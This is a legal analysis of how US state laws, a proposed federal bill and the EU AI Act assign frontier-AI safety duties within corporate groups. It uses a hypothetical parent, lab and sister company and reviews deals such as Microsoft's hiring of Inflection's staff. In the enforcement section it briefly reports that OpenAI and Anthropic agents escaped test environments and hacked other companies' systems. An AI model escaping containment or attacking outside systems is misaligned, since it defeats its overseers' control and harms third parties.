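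There is a reasonable case for leaving the duties with the developer. The company that trained a model knows the most about it and can usually control who gets a copy, whereas a robotaxi company with the same parent could do little to test it. California's legislature also wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier", and a group's revenue is a fair measure of what its lab can afford. But the law places no duties on the parent unless it is also a frontier developer, even though a parent may set the lab's budget, appoint its directors and choose its launch dates.

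Other rules also apply only to the developer. If a parent's chief executive misleads the public about how the lab manages catastrophic risk, the parent probably hasn't broken these laws, unless it is a developer itself. SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from silencing or punishing staff who are responsible for managing the risk of serious incidents. In some corporate groups, a different company employs those staff, as other Alphabet companies do for DeepMind Technologies. That employer might fall outside the rule, although California's general whistleblower law would still apply to it.

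The limits of the "frontier developer" definition can disadvantage a corporate group. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a frontier developer. Read literally, this exemption would not cover a contract signed only by a sister company.

Neither law defines "control". Majority ownership is presumably enough, while a company with a minority stake, as Google and Amazon have in Anthropic, would usually not be an affiliate.

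### A parent, a lab and a sister company

Calder, the hypothetical parent company, wholly owns Calder Lab and Wren. Suppose Calder's board approves a training run and Calder pays $2 billion for it. Calder Lab's engineers carry it out, and Wren sells the resulting chatbot in California and New York. Last year Calder Lab earned $20 million, Wren earned $300 million and Calder earned $10 billion from its other businesses.

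Calder Lab trained the model, so it is a frontier developer. Its revenue and Wren's total only $320 million, but adding Calder's makes it a large frontier developer.

Calder may also be a frontier developer, if approving and funding the run counts as initiating it. Neither law defines "initiated". The word may just cover a developer that has started a training run but not finished it. The rest of the definition supports this reading, because it covers computing power that a person "has used" or "intends to use". On that reading, the lab initiated the training when its engineers started the run, and Calder only paid for it.

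"Initiated" could also cover a company that has someone else do the training. Under this reading, a company could not avoid the duties by ordering a frontier model from a contractor and owning the result. Calder's position would then depend on what its board did. If the board decided that the group needed the model and told the lab to build it, Calder plausibly initiated the training. If the board only approved the lab's annual budget, Calder looks more like an investor.

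SB 53 requires courts to interpret it "liberally" to achieve its purposes, which supports the broader reading. However, the definition seems to require that a developer use computing power, and Calder could reply that it never used any. That argument would be weaker if Calder owned the data centre.

Neither law limits a model to one developer, so Calder and the lab could both have duties, and they could probably adopt the same framework. Google may be in a similar position. If DeepMind Technologies helped train a Gemini model at Google LLC's request, there would be a good argument that both companies were frontier developers.

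### Is a sister company a third party?

When Calder Lab gives Wren the model to sell, that counts as deployment only if Wren is a "third party", a term neither law defines. Wren may count as one because it is a separate legal person, and the drafters, who had already defined "affiliate", could easily have excluded affiliates. However, people in business often use "third party" to mean someone outside the corporate group, and a manager at Calder might well describe Wren's use of the model as internal.

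If Wren is a third party, the lab must publish its transparency report by the time of the handover. Otherwise, the handover is internal use. The lab's framework must still address the risks of internal use, but the lab reports on them only to the state, in confidence.

If the handover counts as internal, a frontier model could reach millions of people without anyone publishing a transparency report. Only a frontier developer has to publish one, and Wren, which sells the chatbot to the public, hasn't trained anything. The lab could argue that it never gave the model to a third party.

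A court would probably avoid this result. It could treat Wren as a third party, or find that the lab had made the model available to the public through Wren. A cautious lab would avoid the argument by publishing the report before the handover.

The same gap affects incident reports. In California, a frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. In New York, it must report within 72 hours of determining that an incident has occurred, or of learning enough to reasonably believe that one has. Wren deals with the customers and may well hear of an incident first, but neither law requires Wren to tell the lab. Calder could solve this by requiring Wren to tell the lab immediately.

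### Whose framework counts?

Suppose Calder Lab's framework relies on a filter that blocks questions about biological weapons, and Wren turns the filter off because it annoys customers. Wren has no framework of its own, so it hasn't broken one. Whether the lab has broken its framework depends on the wording. The lab would be answerable for what Wren did if it promised to keep the filter in place wherever the model runs, but might not be if it only promised to "provide" a filter.

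The lab therefore has a legal reason to promise less about its sister companies, even though customers would be safer if it promised more. If someone is hurt, New York's law doesn't stop a large developer from arguing that another person or entity was responsible, so the lab could blame Wren. Even if Calder ordered Wren to turn the filter off, the state couldn't penalise Calder under these provisions unless Calder was itself a large frontier developer.

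A framework that the parent publishes for the whole group, as Microsoft does, could satisfy the law if the developer adopts it as its own. Only the developer would have a duty to comply. OpenAI seems to read SB 53 this way, since the company makes only OpenAI OpCo LLC responsible for complying with it.

### "Acting in concert"

New York's definition of "person" may be broad enough to cover the rest of the corporate group. It lists the usual kinds of business and ends with any other "nongovernmental organization or group of persons acting in concert". If Calder, Calder Lab and Wren were such a group, they could together be the frontier developer. Wren's sales would then count as deployment by the developer, and turning off the filter could breach the developer's framework.

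This can't be true of every corporate group. If companies with the same parent were automatically one person, legislators wouldn't have needed to add affiliates' revenue to the developer's. The law also refers to the "ultimate parent" of a developer, which implies that a parent and a developer are normally separate. A court might even limit the phrase to informal associations, because it comes at the end of a list of business forms.

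A more plausible reading is that companies act in concert when they carry out a particular project together. Calder and the lab jointly planned and paid for the training run, so they might qualify. Wren probably would not if it only received the finished model, but might if it had helped design the model for its customers.

SB 53 doesn't define "person", so a California court would have to rely on the word's general legal meaning, which includes companies as well as people. The definition of "affiliate" would make little sense if "person" excluded companies. California's main consumer privacy law defines "person" to include groups acting in concert, so the legislature knew how to write a broader definition. Because SB 53 lacks that wording, it is harder in California than in New York to argue that a whole corporate group is one developer.

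### Naming the parent in New York

From January 2027, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement with a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The statement must give the developer's identity, every name it does business under, its addresses and its contacts.

The statement must also identify certain owners. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer lists everyone who beneficially owns at least 5% of it or did so in the previous five years. If the ultimate parent is publicly traded, the developer lists only those who own at least half. Calder Lab would list Calder if Calder were publicly traded. If Calder were private, the lab would probably also have to name Calder's larger shareholders, because they own part of the lab through Calder.

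This could answer a question that Google DeepMind's framework leaves open. "Google DeepMind" is not the name of any known company, but the company that files for Gemini will have to list that name if it does business under it. The office must publish a list of the developers that have filed, although the law doesn't clearly require it to publish everything in their statements.

A developer must renew its statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or "ownership of the frontier model is transferred". The wording makes no exception for transfers within a group, so Calder Lab would have to file again if it sold the model to Calder for tax reasons. New York would then know that the company with the framework no longer owned the model. But Calder wouldn't become a frontier developer just by owning it.

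The statement doesn't have to list sister companies, so Wren might not appear in it. Wren could still face a penalty, because the office can charge "any person" $1,000 a day for deploying or operating a "large frontier model" in New York without a current statement on file. The law doesn't define "large frontier model", which may make this provision hard to use.

### Illinois and the next set of rules

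Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The Act's requirement to have a framework takes effect in January 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same definition of "affiliate" and the same $500 million threshold, and its definition of "person" includes groups acting in concert. Its definition of "frontier developer" differs slightly because it covers a person who "trains, or initiates the training of" a frontier model, without separately requiring that the person used or intended to use the computing power. Calder would therefore find it harder to argue that it isn't a frontier developer because only the lab used the computers.

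Illinois, unlike California and New York, also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the law's requirements. In a corporate group, the audit might reveal that the lab's safety chief can't stop a sister company's launch. The auditor can see all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, but the law doesn't mention affiliates' records, and a sister company might refuse to hand them over.

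State officials have some room to clarify these definitions. By 1 January 2027 and every year after, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". It must consider how easily a company can tell in advance whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check. Only the legislature can adopt its recommendations. An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust the definition of a developer by regulation, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. New York's new office can write rules to implement the state's law, so it may be able to settle whether a sister company is a third party.

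### Would Congress replace the state laws?

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. It would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models but would still let them regulate how companies deploy and distribute models, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*.

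Commentators disagree about how the draft would affect the three state laws. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that it could displace all of them. Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* lists several California and Illinois measures and reports that the draft would not override them.

DLA Piper's view is more convincing for the duty to have a framework, which applies to companies because they train models, even if they never release them. The duty to publish transparency reports might survive, because it applies only when a developer deploys a model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) calls the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety yet proposed, but argues that, as written, it would do more harm than good because it would displace so much state law.

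In July Obernolte and a Republican colleague, Scott Franklin, proposed a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reported that the sponsors want uniform national standards instead of rules that vary by state. The bill would still let state attorneys general help enforce the federal rules.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier developer much as the states do, but as an "entity" rather than a "person". It counts affiliates' spending on AI as well as their revenue, so Calder's $2 billion would help make Calder Lab a large developer. The highest tier, for "very large" developers, starts at $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years. These developers would need a federally licensed organisation to assess whether their safeguards were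 adequate. The duties still fall on the developer in every tier.

| | California | New York | Illinois | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framework duty starts | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 | One year after enactment |
| Threshold for a large developer, including affiliates | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $500 million in revenue last year | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
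| Can a group acting in concert be the developer? | Not mentioned | Possibly | Possibly | Not mentioned |
| Maximum penalty for breaking own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |
| Ownership statement | None | Every two years | Every year | Every year |

Because the federal bill's penalty would apply daily, a developer that ignored its framework for 30 days could owe $30 million under the bill, but perhaps only $1 million in California if a court treated the whole period as one violation.

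The bill's definition of "affiliate" seems to contain a mistake. The state laws cover control "directly or indirectly", but the bill covers only control through an intermediary. On a literal reading, a parent that owns its lab directly is not an affiliate, so neither Calder's revenue nor its $2 billion would count. The lab could then fall below the federal threshold for a large developer and need no framework under the bill, even though its parent had paid for the whole training run.

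## Who is the "provider" under the EU AI Act?

The EU's AI Act puts its duties for general-purpose AI models on the "provider". California and New York identify the responsible company by who trained the model, but the EU definition also depends on who put the model on the European market and under whose name. In a large group, those may be three different companies.

### The definition

Under Article 3(3), the provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has someone else develop it, and places it on the EU market "under its own name or trademark". The provider can be a company, a public body or an individual, anywhere in the world, and does not have to charge for the model.

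Placing a model on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time as part of a commercial activity. In its July 2025 guidelines, the European Commission says this includes providing access through an online interface, a download, a cloud service or a chatbot.

Providers must generally document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. A lab's safety framework covers many of the same tasks, and the definition of "provider" determines which company in the group must legally carry them out.

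### The Commission's examples

If a company has a contractor develop a model and then markets that model, the company is the provider, not the contractor. A developer that uploads its model to someone else's online repository remains the provider.

If several organisations develop a model for a consortium that places it on the market, the provider is usually the coordinator, but it might be the consortium itself. The Commission would decide case by case.

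A provider that builds a model into its own product and puts that product on the market has also put the model on the market, so it can't avoid its duties by never selling the model separately.

The Commission also treats a model as placed on the market if a company uses it in internal processes that are essential to a product or service for others, or that affect people's rights in the EU. Suppose Calder owns an insurer that uses an unreleased model from Calder Lab to decide claims in France. In California, the lab could argue that it had never given the model to a third party. That argument would be much weaker in the EU, because the insurer's use may be enough to place the model on the market.

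If a developer supplies a model to another company outside the EU, and that company builds it into a product it sells in the EU, the developer is normally the model's provider. The developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", in which case the company selling the product becomes the provider.

Calder Lab could therefore forbid its sister company Wren to use a model in Europe. If Wren launched its homework assistant in France anyway, Wren would have to assess the systemic risks of a model it hadn't trained, even if its fine-tuning was far below the one-third threshold. If Calder's managers had approved both the ban and the launch, the Commission would have good reason to doubt the exclusion, but the guidelines don't cover that situation.

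### A lab, a parent's brand and an Irish subsidiary

Suppose Calder Lab trains a model in the United States, Calder owns the trademark on it, and a new subsidiary, Calder Ireland, sells it across Europe. Any of the three could plausibly be the provider, and none of the Commission's examples involves companies with the same parent.

Calder Lab developed the model and may also have placed it on the market by supplying it to Calder Ireland, because the Commission normally treats a developer as the provider once it makes a model available to a business in the EU. But the lab could reply that transferring a model within the group isn't a commercial supply, and that its parent owns the trademark.

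Calder owns the trademark, and if its board ordered the model, then Calder had the lab develop it. But Calder sells nothing in Europe itself, so anyone calling Calder the provider would have to argue that it places the model on the market through its subsidiary.

Calder Ireland sells the model, but to be the provider it must also have had the model developed and be selling it under its own name or trademark. Contracts within the group could arrange this, for example by having Calder Ireland pay part of the development costs and license the trademark. The guidelines don't explain whether a licensed trademark is a company's "own", or how much say Calder Ireland would need over the model's development.

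The consortium example suggests that the provider is the company that coordinates the work, which would more likely be Calder or the lab. But a group that wants its Irish subsidiary to be the provider can probably make a reasonable case.

The choice has practical effects. The European Commission notes in its FAQ that a provider based outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative there before placing its model on the market, but Calder Ireland wouldn't need one.

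Calder Ireland would, however, have to assess and reduce the risks of a model that the lab controls. It can't order the lab to run a test or its parent to delay the American launch. It can refuse to sell the model in Europe, but only if its directors are willing to defy the parent that appointed them.

The choice may also affect who supervises the finished product. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules for general-purpose models, also monitors AI systems built on those models when the model and the system have the same provider. If Calder Ireland provides the model and Wren provides an app built on it, then on a literal reading national authorities would supervise the app.

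### Which companies the groups name

Summaries of training data are the best public evidence of which entity a corporate group treats as the provider, because the template for them starts with the provider's name.

Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) names Google Ireland Limited as the provider of the Gemini 3 Pro family. Google names the same company for its Gemma 4 models. Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for its Muse Spark model names Meta Platforms Ireland Limited. Microsoft's *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2.6 / 2.6-Flash* (2026) also names an Irish subsidiary, but calls it the "model developer". The different label may mean little, since Microsoft's form includes extra questions that resemble those in a Californian law on training data, which applies to "developers".

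xAI is the exception. SpacexAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated in August for Grok 4.6, names an American company, SpacexAI LLC, and notes that it was formerly xAI LLC. The July version, xAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), uses the old name and the same address in Palo Alto.

| Group | Company named | Model | Authorised representative |
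|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Google Ireland Limited | Gemini 3 Pro family, Gemma 4 | Left blank |
| Meta | Meta Platforms Ireland Limited | Muse Spark | A link to a help page |
| Microsoft | Microsoft Ireland Operations Limited | MAI-Image-2.6 | An email address |
| xAI | SpacexAI LLC, California | Grok 4.6 | EDSR, Tallinn |

Google probably left the representative field blank because an Irish provider doesn't need a representative. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives that reason explicitly for its own provider, OpenAI Ireland Ltd.

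These entries show which company each group puts forward as the provider, but the Commission doesn't have to accept that choice. Google usually credits Google DeepMind with building Gemini, so Google Ireland's status as provider presumably depends on having had the model developed for it. The contracts that would show this aren't public. The Code of Practice's list of signatories, by contrast, includes "Google" and "Microsoft". If the Irish companies are the providers, those signatures must bind them to make sense.

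For many models, outsiders can't find even this much. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, an index by a research lab at Trinity College Dublin, reports 80 summaries and lists 46 models that appear to need one but have none that the researchers could find. Fourteen of the 46 are Google's. Google might dispute some of these. For example, the list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google says is covered by its summary for the Gemini 3 Pro family. The European Commission sometimes allows models to share a summary.

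### How competition law reaches a parent

EU competition law applies to an "undertaking", an economic unit that may consist of several legal persons. If a subsidiary joins a cartel, the Commission can fine the parent as well, provided the parent had decisive influence over how the subsidiary behaved in the market. The maximum fine is 10% of the whole undertaking's worldwide turnover.

The leading case is *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009). The Commission had fined the Dutch chemicals company Akzo Nobel and several of its subsidiaries about €21 million over a cartel in choline chloride, an animal feed additive. The EU's Court of Justice held that when a parent owns all of a subsidiary, the court presumes that the parent exercises decisive influence over it unless the parent proves otherwise. It therefore rejected Akzo Nobel's argument that the Commission needed evidence of influence beyond ownership.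 Later judgments applied the presumption to parents that own nearly all of a subsidiary, and parents have seldom rebutted it.

This departs sharply from *Salomon*, but it doesn't make every company in a group liable for all the others. In *Sumal* (2021), the court allowed a victim of a cartel to sue a subsidiary over its parent's conduct only if the subsidiary's own business was linked to the cartel. If a similar rule applied to AI, a fault in Gemini wouldn't automatically make Waymo liable.

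### From cartels to personal data

The Court of Justice has applied part of this doctrine to data protection. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) caps the most serious fines at €20 million or, for an undertaking, 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. According to a recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of an EU law, "undertaking" has the same meaning in the GDPR as in competition law.

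*Deutsche Wohnen* (2023) concerned a fine of more than €14 million that the Berlin data protection authority imposed on a German property company for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. On the main issue, the court held that the authority didn't have to identify an individual at fault, though the company must have acted intentionally or negligently. It also explained that the competition-law meaning of "undertaking" matters for calculating the fine, not for deciding whether a company is liable. So a parent's turnover can raise the maximum fine on a subsidiary even if the parent hasn't broken the law.

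*ILVA* (2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that had kept the data of at least 350,000 former customers for too long. Prosecutors asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, based partly on the turnover of the group that owned ILVA. The trial court considered only ILVA's turnover and imposed 100,000 kroner. On a reference from the appeal court, the Court of Justice ruled that the maximum fine depends on the undertaking's turnover. Judges should also consider the undertaking when setting the actual fine, because it has to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive for the business that bears it.

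### Whose turnover counts under the AI Act?

Article 101 of the AI Act lets the Commission fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of "their annual total worldwide turnover" or €15 million, whichever is higher. The article doesn't use the word "undertaking".

If Calder Ireland is the provider and has a turnover of €400 million, 3% of that is €12 million, so the maximum fine is €15 million. If the Commission can count the whole group's turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million.

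The wording favours the lower figure. "Their" refers to the providers, and the Act defines a provider as a person or body, not an economic unit. Article 99, which covers most other breaches of the Act, refers to an "undertaking", so the legislators knew the term and left it out of Article 101. The AI Act also has no recital like the one the court relied on in the GDPR cases. A company could also argue that penalties must be foreseeable and that a twentyfold increase needs a clearer basis.

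The argument for counting the whole group's turnover is that the fine is meant to deter. A group that can choose which of its companies is the provider could choose one with little revenue, and a fine the parent barely notices won't deter it. It would also be odd if the seller of a recruitment tool risked a fine based on its group's turnover under Article 99, but the provider of a frontier model didn't. Article 101 requires fines to be effective, proportionate and dissuasive, the same phrase that mattered in *ILVA*.

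The narrower reading of the maximum seems stronger, because courts are reluctant to extend a penalty beyond its text. But *ILVA* may still affect the size of a fine within that limit. If Calder Ireland's maximum is €15 million, the Commission could cite Calder's wealth as a reason to impose the full amount.

The question is less urgent for the groups in the table than for Calder. The Irish subsidiaries of Google, Meta and Microsoft also sell advertising or software across many countries and have reported revenues of tens of billions of euros a year. For a provider with €40 billion in revenue, a fine of 3% would be €1.2 billion. The maximum fine for a start-up's new Irish subsidiary could be far lower.

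Even a fine based on the group's turnover would not give the parent any duties of its own. The Commission's power to withdraw a model from the market may therefore be more useful than its power to fine. If it withdrew Gemini from the European market, Google would lose the business whichever company it had named as provider.

### The first enforcement steps

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now evaluate models, restrict access to them and impose fines (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, but the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, didn't name the companies that received them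 (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

The Commission has since concentrated on OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents escaped from test environments and hacked other companies' systems. In September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By mid-October the AI Office was investigating both companies, although lawyers disagreed about whether the Act covered the incidents (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). Some argued that its research exemption applied. The Commission was still questioning the companies in November (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported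 that formal investigations could open that month.

Press reports refer to "OpenAI" and "Anthropic" without naming the legal entities the Commission is dealing with. The distinction could matter for OpenAI, because the provider of GPT-6 Astra is OpenAI Ireland Ltd, but an American company in the group may well have run the tests that went wrong. If so, the Commission would have to decide whether the Irish company is responsible for tests it didn't run, or whether the American company is also a provider. If it imposed a fine, it would also have to decide whether to base it on the Irish company's turnover or the group's.

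## What happens to a lab's promises when a larger company buys it or hires its staff?

The laws of California, New York and the EU determine which company is responsible by what it has trained or put on sale. But a lab can change owners, or lose nearly all its staff to a larger company, within months of making a promise. Whether the promise carries over to that company depends largely on how it structures the deal.

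A lab keeps its obligations if another company buys its shares. The obligations usually stay with the lab even if the buyer takes only its assets, but if the companies merge, the surviving company inherits them. In a licence-and-hire deal, a large company licenses a start-up's technology and hires most of its staff without buying the start-up. Microsoft's 2024 deal with Inflection AI is the best-documented example.

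### What Inflection had promised

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, started Inflection in March 2022 with the researcher Karén Simonyan and the investor Reid Hoffman. The company trained its own large models and used them in Pi, a chatbot meant to be a friendly companion. Inflection was one of the seven companies that made the White House commitments in July 2023, and the first to sign, according to Inflection AI's *Inflection-2*. In *The precautionary principle* (2023), published the day the commitments were announced, Inflection said safety was the reason its founders had started the company.

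Three months later, Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) described the company's safety practices. An in-house safety team, independent of the product and technical teams, reviewed each model before launch and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. Inflection would not release a model that failed the review. It also hired outside experts to look for dangerous behaviour and was investigating whether its models posed a biosecurity risk. The legal team and the chief executive reviewed all the training data. Much of this was more specific than the White House text, but it depended on Inflection keeping a safety team and a chief executive who took an interest in safety.

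### The deal with Microsoft

On 19 March 2024 Microsoft announced that Suleyman and Simonyan would lead a new organisation, Microsoft AI. Bloomberg's *Microsoft to Pay Inflection AI $650 Million After Hiring Staff* (2024) reported that most of Inflection's 70 employees were joining them, and that most of the $650 million was for a licence to Inflection's software. The Decoder's *Microsoft's $650 million Inflection deal could be a ploy* divided the sum into $620 million for the licence and $30 million for giving up legal claims over the hiring. Reuters' *Microsoft pays Inflection $650 million in licensing deal while poaching top talents* reported that Inflection used the licence fee to pay investors, some of whom received 1.5 times their investment. Bloomberg and Reuters both relied on an unnamed source.

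The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) investigated whether the deal amounted to a merger. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024) lists the main parts of the deal but omits the sums. Besides the job offers, the licence and the waiver of claims, Microsoft increased Inflection's line of credit and agreed to give it technical help for a time. Former Inflection employees who now worked for Microsoft provided that help.

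Microsoft argued that it had only hired people and licensed some technology. The employees had resigned individually, and no offer depended on anyone else accepting. Inflection still owned its products and could license them to other companies. Microsoft added that it had no use for a second chatbot, Pi's users or another trademark.

The CMA disagreed. The test in UK merger law is whether two "enterprises" have come under common control, and the law defines an enterprise by its business activities, not by the legal entity that carries them out. The CMA considered the team's shared know-how enough to count as an enterprise, because AI technology quickly becomes obsolete unless people who understand it keep developing it. It also found that the team had continued at least Inflection's consumer AI work inside Microsoft. The deal was therefore a merger under UK law. The CMA still cleared it in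 September 2024, because Pi had few users and put little pressure on its competitors. It was the first published decision by a competition authority on a deal of this kind, according to Sullivan & Cromwell's *UK Merger Control* (2024).

### Why the promise stayed behind

Merger law covered the transfer of Inflection's work to Microsoft, but Inflection's pledges stayed with Inflection AI, Inc., the company that made them. American courts sometimes hold a company that buys another's assets responsible for the seller's liabilities. They may do so if the buyer agreed to take on the liabilities, the sale was in substance a merger, the buyer is a mere continuation of the seller, or the sale was a fraud on creditors. These grounds would be hard to apply here. To find a merger in substance or a mere continuation, courts generally look for some of the same owners on both sides, and Inflection's investors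 reportedly received cash. Inflection also stayed in business. In any case, a voluntary pledge is probably not a legal liability that a court could transfer.

Under US labour law, an obligation can pass to a new employer along with the workforce. In *NLRB v. Burns International Security Services* (1972), a security firm won the contract to guard an aircraft plant and hired most of its guards there from the previous contractor. The US Supreme Court held that the firm had to bargain with the guards' union but didn't have to honour the union's agreement with the previous contractor. A similar rule for AI could require a company that hires most of a lab's staff to explain which of the lab's safety promises it will keep.

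Microsoft had no such duty. In *Mustafa Suleyman, DeepMind and Inflection Co-founder, joins Microsoft to lead Copilot*, Nadella (2024) told employees that he wanted AI to benefit everyone "safely and responsibly" but did not mention Inflection's pledges.

The practical loss was fairly small, because Microsoft had also made the White House commitments and signed the Seoul commitments two months after the hires. Suleyman's team also came under Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard. Inflection's own policy didn't carry over, including its safety team's power to scrap a feature. Microsoft had reviewers too, but outsiders can't tell whether they had as much power over Suleyman's products. If the new employer had signed nothing, the same people could have continued the same work under no safety pledge.

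The work has since become more ambitious. In March 2026 Suleyman told colleagues that a reorganisation would let him concentrate on Microsoft's superintelligence efforts, according to *Microsoft shuffles more of its senior leadership* (2026). Microsoft's frontier framework, not Inflection's 2023 policy, now determines how the company tests the most powerful models those efforts produce.

### Inflection after the deal

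Inflection signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, although it had lost almost its entire team in March. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) lists Inflection and Microsoft as separate signatories. Hoffman, who was also a Microsoft director, provided a statement as Inflection's co-founder. In it, he looked forward to discussing "our safety framework" at the next summit, in France.

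Inflection doesn't appear to have published a safety framework. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists it among the Seoul signatories that had yet to publish one. METR's December 2025 survey lists Microsoft among the twelve companies with published frameworks, but not Inflection. Inflection's 2023 policy is a poor substitute because it sets no threshold of severe risk at which the company would stop developing a model.

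By then Inflection's new chief executive, Sean White, had hired new managers and begun selling AI to developers and large companies, which he called "our new focus" in *Redefining the Future of AI*. He kept Pi running, though Inflection limited free use in August 2024. In Tech Brew's *Inflection's CEO on how the startup has pivoted in the past year* (2025), White said Inflection was still training new models but would not join the race to build the largest systems.

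White also stressed that Inflection was independent and that Microsoft had only licensed its code and intellectual property. Fridman (2026), in a law review comment on such deals, calls Inflection a "shell" and argues that Microsoft took over its old mission. White is right about the legal position, and "shell" is a little harsh for a company with products and customers. But Fridman's account better explains what happened to the safety promises, because the people most likely to build a dangerous model had left.

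The White House commitments on particular models applied only to models more powerful than the industry frontier. A company that stops building such models can hardly break those commitments, so Inflection may have kept them without taking any action. Inflection also promised in Seoul to publish a framework by the French summit of February 2025, and that deadline makes it much easier to see that Inflection failed to do so on time.

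### Later licence-and-hire deals

Scale AI, which prepares training data for AI developers, was one of eight companies that joined the White House commitments later in 2023 (Longterm Wiki, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies*). In June 2025, Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to work on superintelligence (O'Brien, *Meta ramps up AI efforts by paying $14.3 billion*, 2025). The shares carry no voting rights (Axios, *Meta finalizes $15 billion deal for Scale AI stake*, 2025). Wang kept his seat on Scale's board, and the company continued to operate independently (Chang and Chen, *Meta finalizes investment in Scale AI, recruits CEO to build AGI team*).

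Scale's pledge still applied to Scale after Wang left for Meta, where he came under Meta's pledge. Meta would struggle to make Scale keep or drop its promises, because Meta's shares in Scale carry no vote. Scale's pledge mattered little anyway, since the company mainly supplied data to others that trained frontier models.

Scale's customers responded faster than any regulator. Google, its largest client, and OpenAI ended their contracts because they feared that their confidential information would reach Meta, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Senator Warren's office (2026) noted that Scale cut 200 full-time jobs and ended work with 500 contractors within weeks of the deal. The customers could leave without proving that Scale had broken a promise.

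Google's deal with Windsurf, which made an AI coding assistant, split the company even more thoroughly. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's two co-founders and its research team and licensed its technology. Another start-up, Cognition AI, later acquired the rest. Windsurf had not signed the White House or Seoul commitments. If it had, those commitments would have passed to Cognition with the company, while the researchers best able to carry them out worked for Google.

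American regulators have begun to look at these deals. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said in January 2026 that the agency wanted to make sure companies weren't using them to avoid merger review. Nobody had yet reversed one, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. In February, Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren, Ron Wyden and Richard Blumenthal urged the FTC and the Justice Department to block or reverse any that broke antitrust law. Doing so might restore competition, but antitrust law gives the agencies no obvious reason to ask what happened to a start-up's safety promises.

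Suppose a start-up trained a model above the computing threshold in California's SB 53, then made a deal on Inflection's terms. If the whole $620 million licence fee counted as revenue for that year, the start-up would become a large frontier developer under the law the year after. It would then have to publish and follow a safety framework, with almost no staff left to write one. The company that bought the licence would have no such duty for the model, because it had not trained it.

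### DeepMind's conditions

Google bought the whole of DeepMind in January 2014 for a reported £400 million, so DeepMind continued to exist as a company. Its founders obtained two unusual conditions from Google: an ethics board to oversee the technology and a ban on military use. In 2024, *Time* magazine described the ban as a promise that DeepMind's technology would never be used for military or surveillance purposes.

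Neither Google nor DeepMind has published the terms. In 2019 the journalist Hal Hodson reported in *1843*, a sister magazine of *The Economist*, that an "Ethics and Safety Review Agreement" gave the ethics board control over any artificial general intelligence that DeepMind built. Google never published a list of the board's members. According to Parmy Olson's book *Supremacy* (2024), the board met in 2015 at the headquarters of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, and Google then abandoned the board.

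If the agreement was between Google and DeepMind, it was weak because Google controlled both companies once the sale was complete and could have them change or cancel it at any time. The founders would have been in a better position if they had signed it personally, but they would still have had to sue their own employer to enforce it. DeepMind's best chance to demand an outside enforcer was before the sale, when it could still refuse to sell.

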